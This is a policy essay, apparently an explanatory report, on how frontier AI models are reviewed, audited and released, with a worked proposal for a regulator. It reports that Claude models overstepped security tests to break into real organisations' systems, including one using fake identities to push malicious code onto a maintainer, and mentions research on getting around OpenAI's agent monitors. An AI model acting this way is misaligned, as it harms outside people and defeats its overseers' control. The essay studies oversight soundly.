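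Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in saying METR can't be a meaningful check. METR took no payment for the November work apart from free tokens, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had plausibly crossed its threshold. Preparing for a reviewer can also expose mistakes before the reviewer reads anything. After some Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company was collecting material for METR when it noticed it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

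A reviewer can also attack a system directly instead of judging an argument about it, and a successful attack is hard to dismiss even if people question the reviewer's friendships. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for ways around the software that monitors AI agents inside OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities and that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live system, though METR has not verified the fixes.

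METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that companies do not always need to hide important evidence. In this pilot, METR assessed the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. METR stated that the report's redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

METR also looks more independent than some of the alternatives. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet another of its evaluators is Accenture, a consultancy that agreed in December 2025 to set up a business group to sell services that use Claude. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it earns more if customers trust Claude.

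### Government testing by agreement

Government laboratories avoid most of these financial ties, though they still need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements let that body examine major new models before and after release. It and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and OpenAI's o1 soon afterwards.

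Neither laboratory could stop a release or require a company to take part in testing. Executive Order 14409 kept testing voluntary in 2026, although the administration's use of export controls made refusal riskier. Open-weight models can be tested without the developer's permission because anyone can download them. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published an unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

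The British institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 shows what a government tester can find. The institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic had switched off the anti-hacking safeguards included in its general releases, and the institute deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code.

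The institute published its account on August 4, more than eleven weeks before Anthropic published its own, so it had much more control over the story than METR had over its November evidence. The incident also exposed a fault in the institute's own method, which shows that outside reviewers need review too. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

| | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Access | Who sets the question | Who controls publication |
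|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic, by writing the report | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto and redactions |
| METR's November assessment | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | METR and Anthropic, though Anthropic dropped one check | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
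| Britain's AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share | The institute | The institute, which published the Mythos 5 incident itself |
| CAISI | The American government | Taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share, and any open weights | CAISI | The American government |

Government funding protects a laboratory from pressure by companies but not by politicians, as the reported order to CAISI to stop publishing suggests. METR could at least criticise Anthropic's redactions in public, while a government employee may find it harder to criticise redactions by the government.

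### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

A developer can influence a test before any reviewer uses it. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with less than 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

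OpenAI also owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. It had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the project. Epoch had told only some of them that an AI company was providing money, and had not named the company. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that this was a mistake. He said Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors.

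There is no evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 per cent of the problems, but OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, on an earlier set of problems. Even if nobody cheated, the gap between the two scores is a reason to be careful with a developer's own score.

Epoch published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see. It arranged for OpenAI not to see the solutions to about 50 problems, so that Epoch could check whether a model did worse on those. It also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to their work before they agreed to take part.

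Withholding solutions is a stronger remedy than disclosure because it protects the benchmark score whether or not anyone reads the disclosure. Readers of the score may respond to disclosure as little as the Dutch and French doctors did. Telling contributors about the funding serves a separate purpose, which is to let mathematicians refuse to help a company they distrust.

### Auditors before standards

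The next round of reviews will come from paid auditors. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

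The companies will therefore have chosen their auditors a month before the standards are due. A company in a hurry will tend to hire a firm it already knows, and by then that firm may have started planning its work around the company's existing procedures. If the standards are late or vague, those procedures could become the benchmark by default. The White House could reduce this risk by making the first contracts temporary and letting companies confirm or replace their auditors once the standards exist.

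Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. The delay gives the state time to learn from the federal pledges, although a federal law overriding state rules could end the audits before they begin.

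Annual audits are also poorly suited to release decisions. If Arden's auditor reports each January and Arden releases a model in February, the auditor may not review that release for 11 months. By then the model may have a successor. Annual audits are more useful for checking routine practices, such as whether the company keeps complete test records and follows its own procedures.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy the methods that work, scientists could reach their own conclusions, and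 everyone could see which evaluators were good.

Her argument applies more to loss of control than to other things an auditor might examine. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it reported, counted a missing survey answer correctly or restricted access to model weights. METR found the miscounted answer without a settled science of AI risk. But her argument is a good reason not to treat a clean audit as evidence that a model is safe.

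### Licensing auditors and changing who pays

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that a national board accredit AI auditors and help them get access to the systems they examine. Accreditation could set minimum skills, bar auditors with financial ties and let officials expel dishonest ones. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed grading the audits as well. Their lowest level is a limited check over a fixed period, and their highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could then distinguish a review based only on a company's report, like METR's in October, from a much deeper investigation.

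An early version of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers would have had a reason to volunteer, because certification gave them some protection from lawsuits. Opponents objected to weakening people's right to sue. Competition between certifiers would also favor easier tests. If one certifier requires Arden to run the practice network and another accepts the 200 questions, Arden will hire the second. To prevent this, the state would have to approve the tests as well as the certifiers, which would take much of the expertise it had hoped the certifiers would provide.

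Accreditation could also come too early. Officials might write today's immature methods into the requirements, or favour large consultancies that handle paperwork well over small groups that are good at breaking into systems. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A practical examination would test that expertise better than a list of qualifications. For example, applicants could be given a model and asked to find a hidden fault that the examiners already know about.

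Licensing doesn't solve the payment problem, because a licensed auditor still wants the client to come back. Developers could instead pay a fee into a fund run by a public body, which would assign the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks shopped around for credit rating agencies willing to give risky securities high ratings. In response, the US Senate voted in 2010 for a similar system, in which a board would assign the agencies. The final law required a study first, and regulators never introduced the system. Critics argued that assigned agencies would have less reason to compete on quality and that investors would take their ratings as government endorsements.

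Few organisations can test frontier AI well, and an assigned auditor would risk carrying one developer's secrets to its rivals. A developer could use that risk as a reason to restrict access. Officials could partly address this by letting a company reject a proposed auditor once, for a stated reason such as a conflict of interest, and by barring auditors from working for a competitor for a fixed period. Some evaluators would also have to decide whether to take part. METR protects its independence by refusing payment from Anthropic, but an organisation that depends on donations may not be able to examine every major developer every year.

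## A release process built from the evidence

Assigning auditors centrally would settle who examines a frontier model, but not which tests they run or what happens after a bad result. A two-layer process could settle all three. In the first layer, an agency would slowly make standing rules about which models are covered, how to test them, which results count as dangerous and what happens if officials do nothing. In the second, officials would quickly apply those rules to each model. No government runs this proposed process in full, though regulators in other fields have tried many of its parts.

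Choosing tests and reviewing models need different speeds. EPA took almost four years to develop each of its proposals on toxic air pollution, while leading AI companies average about two months between model releases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). There isn't time for a long public argument about tests when a new model is ready. If that argument has already taken place, reviewers can start work on the first day, and a developer with a product to sell can't reopen it.

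### Making the standing rules

Suppose Arden's commission starts over. Before drafting anything, it publicly asks what would show that a model gives serious help to people attacking computer networks. Anyone can answer within 30 days, as with the NTIA's questions on open weights. Arden submits its 200 questions and a security researcher submits a design for the practice network, and neither has a head start because there is no draft yet.

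From that day, anyone who meets with or calls the commission about the rule must file a summary in the docket within two business days. The FCC sets the same deadline, but its requirement normally begins later, once a proposal is public.

The commission also pays for knowledge it would otherwise lack. After their interviews on industry influence, Wei and colleagues recommended independent funding and better access for civil society. The commission gives the researcher $60,000 to build a prototype she can't afford. It also pays an association of hospital network staff, who would have to deal with the attacks. It publishes both grants, so Arden can complain if the money goes only to people who want strict rules.

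In the sixth month the commission publishes a draft and takes comments for 60 days. Commenters state who paid for their work, who paid for the studies they cite and who drafted the comment. Because the Dutch and French doctors barely reacted to funding notes, the commission's staff must also find independent confirmation of any sponsored result the rule depends on, or state that they found none.

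The final rule comes out after nine months. It keeps the 200 questions as a quick first check but bases the decision on the practice network. Testers remove the model's safeguards and give it a day in each of 30 identical copies of the network. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that studies of dangerous capabilities have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. If the commission is worried about models that break in one time in ten, 30 attempts give it a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one break-in (1 − 0.9³⁰). The commission states in the rule that a model that breaks in one time in 20 would still fail all 30 attempts 21 per cent of the time.

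At the current pace, each leading company will release four or five more models during those nine months, so the older tests stay in force until the new ones are ready. The commission also commits to revising the rule a year later. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply.

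Between revisions, anyone can propose a test and get a reasoned answer within 60 days. The commission considers requests to relax safeguards only at the yearly revision and votes on them as one package. Otherwise, a firm that can keep making proposals might get the safeguards removed one by one.

In the proposed process, the commission sets the rules and a separate release office applies them to individual cases. The office cannot change a test or threshold for a model already under review. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the director of the NSA both sets the danger threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this overlap because nobody outside the agencies can catch errors.

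### One model, day by day

Arden now wants to sell access to a new model, Kestrel, and later to publish its weights.

Twenty days before the review starts, Arden registers a test plan with the release office. The plan names the exact model version, the tests and the number of attempts. It also states which results would change Arden's conclusion, as the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) recommends. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that a plan should state which departures from it are acceptable, and Arden's does. The office keeps the plan in a restricted archive so that Arden can't rewrite it later and outsiders can't study it for ideas.

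Arden must also disclose its earlier trial runs and say how it will count refusals. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains that experiments on AI are so cheap that researchers can try many versions without anyone knowing, and that how they treat refusals can substantially change a result. Suppose Arden's earlier model got 82 of the 200 questions right and refused 80. Counting refusals as failures gives 41 per cent. Counting only the 120 questions it answered gives 68 per cent, well over the 60 per cent line. Refusals are relevant if the model stays behind Arden's safeguards, but not if Arden releases the weights, because anyone can then remove the refusals.

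On the same day, a public fund assigns a review team of eight from a list of qualified organisations. Arden can reject one team for a documented conflict of interest but can't choose its replacement. The list excludes any organisation that gets a material share of its revenue from one developer, a test of independence used in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

On day 1, Arden hands over Kestrel, its test logs and its safety case. The 30-day clock starts only if the file is complete. Arden has to state in the safety case what the system includes, where people will use it, what counts as severe harm and how long the argument will stay valid. Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case struggled with missing information on all four points, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

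From day 2 to day 10, six members of the team run the standing tests and repeat a fifth of Arden's own tests. In 30 one-day attempts, Kestrel never breaks in. The testers then go beyond the plan and give Kestrel three attempts of three days each, and it breaks in once. Their report presents the planned and unplanned results separately, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, because testers who keep trying new things will eventually find something.

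From day 11 to day 15, the other two members write the case against release. The DeepMind reviewers similarly brainstormed plausible arguments against the company's conclusion and developed the three most promising into "counter-cases". Kestrel's critics argue that the one-day test understates the danger because real attackers have weeks. They took no part in the testing because critics have a preferred result, which testers should not have.

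The fund pays everyone on the team a flat fee, plus an accuracy bonus if a second team can reproduce the results. Under the advocates model, it would instead pay the critics only if they won. That might make them search harder, but it would also reward exaggeration. An accuracy bonus has also been part of a successful regulatory reform.

Between day 16 and day 19, Arden replies that Kestrel's one success relied on a flaw that most companies have already patched. On day 20, a standing panel of five experts receives both documents. Under the standing rules, it has five days to decide whether the registered results meet the threshold and whether anything else justifies a restriction. A panel member who runs hospital networks says that many hospitals have not patched the flaw. The panel unanimously finds that Kestrel passed the registered test, and votes four to one for paid access on the condition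 that Arden monitors for attempts to use the flaw.

The release office agrees on day 28. It publishes its reasons, the panel's vote and the dissent. A secret annex contains the network's design and the details of the break-in. If the office had wanted to rely on a new measure, it would have had to go back to the panel, a step the FDA skipped with aducanumab.

The office can extend a review once, by 15 days, if it publishes a reason. This should reduce the pressure that produced hurried drug approvals just before deadlines. If the office still makes no decision, paid access goes ahead under the standard conditions in the rules. A developer can't benefit from this default by withholding evidence, because reviewers can report "insufficient evidence", which Kalkar and colleagues want treated as a valid result. The office then treats a test that Arden obstructed as failed. If nobody knows how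 to measure a danger, the reviewers say so and the panel advises on what to do.

Thirty days is a tight schedule, realistic only if the tests already exist and a qualified team is ready to start. The DeepMind review, which relied mainly on published documents, took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. Doing that much work in half a month would take eight people working full time.

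### Open weights and the default

If officials run out of time, paid access can go ahead by default because Arden can still restrict Kestrel or withdraw it. The default for open weights has to be refusal, so Arden may not publish them until the office approves in writing. It can apply for that approval only after 90 days of paid access. Kalkar and colleagues include the reversibility of harm among the criteria for deciding which systems need independent review.

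Waiting to publish a model's weights can be worthwhile even if a hidden danger is unlikely. Suppose publishing Kestrel's weights three months earlier is worth $100 million to Arden and its users. Suppose also that a hidden danger in the weights would cause $10 billion of harm, and that three months of paid use would reveal half of such dangers. Waiting is then worth its cost if the chance of a hidden danger is above 2 per cent (0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $100 million). Delaying paid access would prevent much less harm, because Arden could cut users off when the danger appeared.

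The 90 days also make the default more credible. In the setter model, a ban gives officials little bargaining power if they aren't willing to keep it in place. Here hospitals and businesses can already use Kestrel through Arden, so officials can refuse to allow the release of the weights without depriving everyone of the model.

When Arden applies, the office registers a harder test with the panel's agreement. The office runs 30 attempts of three days each and lets Kestrel use hacking tools that became available after its release. Kestrel breaks in seven times, so the office refuses the application. The model has not changed since the first review, but the tools have improved and will keep improving after any publication of the weights.

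Ball wrote in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but that this could change. The proposed rule allows for both possibilities. Approval should be easy when a model is weak or when equally capable weights are already public. The office compares each model with a baseline that the commission fixes for the year, rather than with the latest release, to keep a series of small increases from adding up. No domestic rule can stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, and each time one does, holding back similar weights at home becomes less useful.

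### How strong the evidence is for each step

The grades in the table are strict. "Strong" means an experiment in real regulation found a large effect. "Suggestive" means correlations, laboratory experiments or regulators' records support the step but have other possible explanations. "Untested for AI" means the step is supported only by reasoning, or by practice elsewhere whose effect nobody has measured well.

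| Step | Main evidence | Grade | Who could start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the question before drafting | Industry's many contacts with EPA before its proposals | Suggestive | An agency now |
| Log meetings from that day | The FCC's rule, whose effect on decisions nobody has measured | Untested for AI | An agency now |
| Pay for missing expertise | Wealthier groups' success with comments, though not a trial of subsidies | Untested for AI | An agency with a budget |
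| Disclose funding and confirm sponsored results | Similar comments from companies and nonprofits they fund, but little reaction from readers to disclosure | Untested for AI | An agency can ask, but may need a statute to compel answers |
| Revise the rules on a fixed date | Reasoning about how quickly thresholds age | Untested for AI | An agency now |
| Register tests in advance | Fewer positive heart trials after registration began | Suggestive | A firm or an agency now |
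| Assign, pay and check reviewers centrally | The randomised experiment in Gujarat | Strong | Firms by agreement, though compulsory fees need a statute |
| Write a case against release | Experiments on assigned critics, and the DeepMind review | Suggestive | A firm or an agency now |
| Let the developer reply, then ask a panel | NICE's university reviewers and committees | Suggestive | An agency now, though protected terms need a statute |
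| Publish reasons, with a secret annex | Court rulings on EPA's duty to explain itself | Suggestive | An agency now, though a statute would help courts enforce it |
| Keep weights private until approval | The setter model, and the impossibility of recall | Untested for AI | Only a legislature |

Only one step gets the top grade, and its evidence comes from pollution audits in which the choice of test was not at issue. Registration has a longer record in medicine, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Registration also can't fix a badly designed test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends independent evaluators partly so that someone checks whether a test's design can support the developer's claim.

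### What could start without a new law

An agency can adopt much of this process on its own. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The next agreements could require registered tests, a written case against release and a public summary. Executive Order 14409 does not authorise mandatory licensing, but nothing in its section on frontier models prevents officials from publishing a question or logging their meetings.

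Firms could start too, by appointing internal challengers, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends. These are experts who search a safety case for flaws and took no part in building it. The six companies that must hire auditors by December 31 under the White House accord could let a third party assign their next auditors. They could also set a deadline for the results, since Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord doesn't say when auditors must finish.

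A legislature would have to do the rest: grant the power to demand access to a model, make fees compulsory, penalise hiding evidence and set the default for open weights. Recent laws provide some of what such a process needs, according to Kalkar and colleagues. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state designate qualified independent evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five such organisations.

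The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require licensed bodies to assess very large developers every six months. At the current pace, a company would release about three models between assessments. Congress could fix this by tying assessments to releases instead of the calendar.

### Delay while rivals release

The proposed review takes a month, about half the average gap between releases, and a foreign rival might use that time to catch up. The White House postponed signing the executive order in May over worries that it could hinder American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

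The delay is no longer than the order already allows, though, and every covered developer follows the same timetable. Arden can also register its plan while it finishes the model. Lorica (2026) describes himself in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* as cautious about new regulation, but still calls short delays for safety testing "a reasonable compromise."

Delay can also hurt security, because defenders need time with a model that finds software flaws. Once the registered tests end on day 10, the release office could let selected hospitals and software maintainers use Kestrel early. The selection criteria should be public, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends for the trusted partners in the executive order. Otherwise early access would become a favour that officials and developers hand out together.

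### Keeping secrets

The commission must keep some information secret, including the practice network's design and the details of any successful attack. It can still publish what harm it tests for, how many attempts it allows and what result counts as dangerous. It can build a new version of the network for each review, so that the published rules don't reveal what the test contains.

Kalkar and colleagues propose several levels of access to results. The company and its overseers get the full report, people settling a dispute get the relevant parts, and the public gets a statement of what the reviewers tested, the overall result and its limits. The secret annex needs its own check, or officials could hide anything embarrassing in it. The reviewers should have the right to say publicly whether the annex affects their conclusion, as METR could in November, and an inspector with security clearance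 should be able to read the whole annex.

For classified work, the Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. These centres do depend on government agencies, so they would protect better against pressure from companies than from officials. The Federation acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time and resources.

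### Burdens that favour large firms

A complicated process can help the biggest companies by making it expensive to compete with them. A flat fee of $2 million per review would take 2 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.005 per cent of one that earns $40 billion. A yearly fee of 0.05 per cent of revenue would charge the smaller company $50,000 and the larger one $20 million. Kalkar and colleagues also favour a sliding scale. A pooled fund makes this possible because the amount a company pays need not match the cost of its own review.

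Besides paying fees, small developers have to prepare a safety case and answer reviewers' questions, so the commission should publish templates and raise its capability threshold as the frontier moves. It shouldn't exempt a model just because its developer is small, since a small company's model can be equally dangerous. Publishing the rules would remove one advantage of the largest firms, which in 2026 could read a White House framework that their smaller rivals couldn't.

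### Lost cooperation from developers

Developers may share less if reviews become unpleasant, and this risk is greatest while the system is voluntary. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it would comply with the executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*), but officials had not yet shown how demanding a review would be. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that too little protection for trade secrets would discourage companies from giving access, and they say nobody has yet established how much protection is enough.

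The proposed process gives developers a fixed timetable, known tests, a right of reply and written reasons, all of which they lacked in the summer of 2026. For disputes over access, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a company objecting to a request must propose an alternative, and an arbitrator then chooses between the two. In a 30-day review, the arbitrator would need to decide within about two days. These terms might keep reasonable developers in a voluntary system, but a company that expects to fail can still leave, which is the best argument for making access a legal duty.

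### Agenda-setting by everyone else

Arden's rivals might also want to steer the rules. One could propose a test that its own models happen to pass and Arden's fail. The commission can guard against this by running each proposed test on several companies' models before adopting it. Rivals could take part openly in making the standing rules. In the review of an Arden model, they could submit evidence of a flaw, but they would not see Arden's file or sit on the panel.

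Philanthropic funders are harder to deal with, because they support many of the people with relevant skills. The few qualified evaluators often share social networks and views of AI risk with developers' staff. The Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, warns that this could produce an ideological "monoculture". Kalkar and colleagues think current laws concentrate too much on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms. They work for organisations that study or evaluate AI, some of which could gain business from broader rules, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The commission should require charities and evaluators to disclose their donors, just as it requires companies to disclose their grants. It should also explain publicly why it included some harms and left out others.

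Pressure from politicians is the hardest to resist. Suppose a president wants to hold back Kestrel because Arden's chief executive criticised him. The release office would have to log the president's call and find a reason connected to a registered test or to the panel's advice, and a court could examine that reason. Fixed terms would help the office and panel resist. But a government willing to replace the commissioners, rewrite the rules and classify everything could still get its way. Kalkar and colleagues leave political and ideological conflicts for further research, and the evidence from drug and air-pollution committees offers no complete solution.

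### Private governance in place of a central regulator

Ball would avoid a central regulator. In his proposal, a government commission licenses several private bodies, each of which writes its own safety standards. A developer can choose one of these bodies and submit to yearly audits. In return, nobody can sue the developer for harm caused by customers who misuse its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body neglects its job, the government can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses the protection.

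Ball has good reasons to distrust a single agency. Many professions stand to lose work to AI, and a central regulator would give all of them one place to lobby. Lawyers or doctors might ask it to require that a licensed professional check any AI output that competes with their services. Governments are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may underfund an agency even when both parties support its work. His example is the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Competing private bodies could also try different methods, including automated monitoring by AI, and companies might trust them with more information.

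The main weakness of this arrangement is that developers choose their regulator. Ball's answer is that revoking a lax regulator's licence would punish every company it certified, so no careful company would want to share one with a careless company. That may work when the regulator is small. But if it certified three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate just as they would over banning a model that hospitals need. Revocation would also probably come after something had gone wrong, which is too late for published weights. Lorica cites credit rating agencies as a precedent and would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests product safety against independent standards.

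Some of Ball's ideas fit well within the two-layer process. The commission could license several private organisations as reviewers and let them compete for assignments on the quality of their work. Funding the system through developers' fees would make it less dependent on Congress. While access is voluntary, developers could receive legal protection in return for taking part. Ball describes a milder form of this protection, in which courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise. A developer that hid evidence during its review should lose that presumption.

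His full proposal is most attractive where politicians have already purged panels and hidden rules, because five private bodies would be harder to control than one release office. But a government commission would still license all five, and a president who controlled that commission could threaten their licences.
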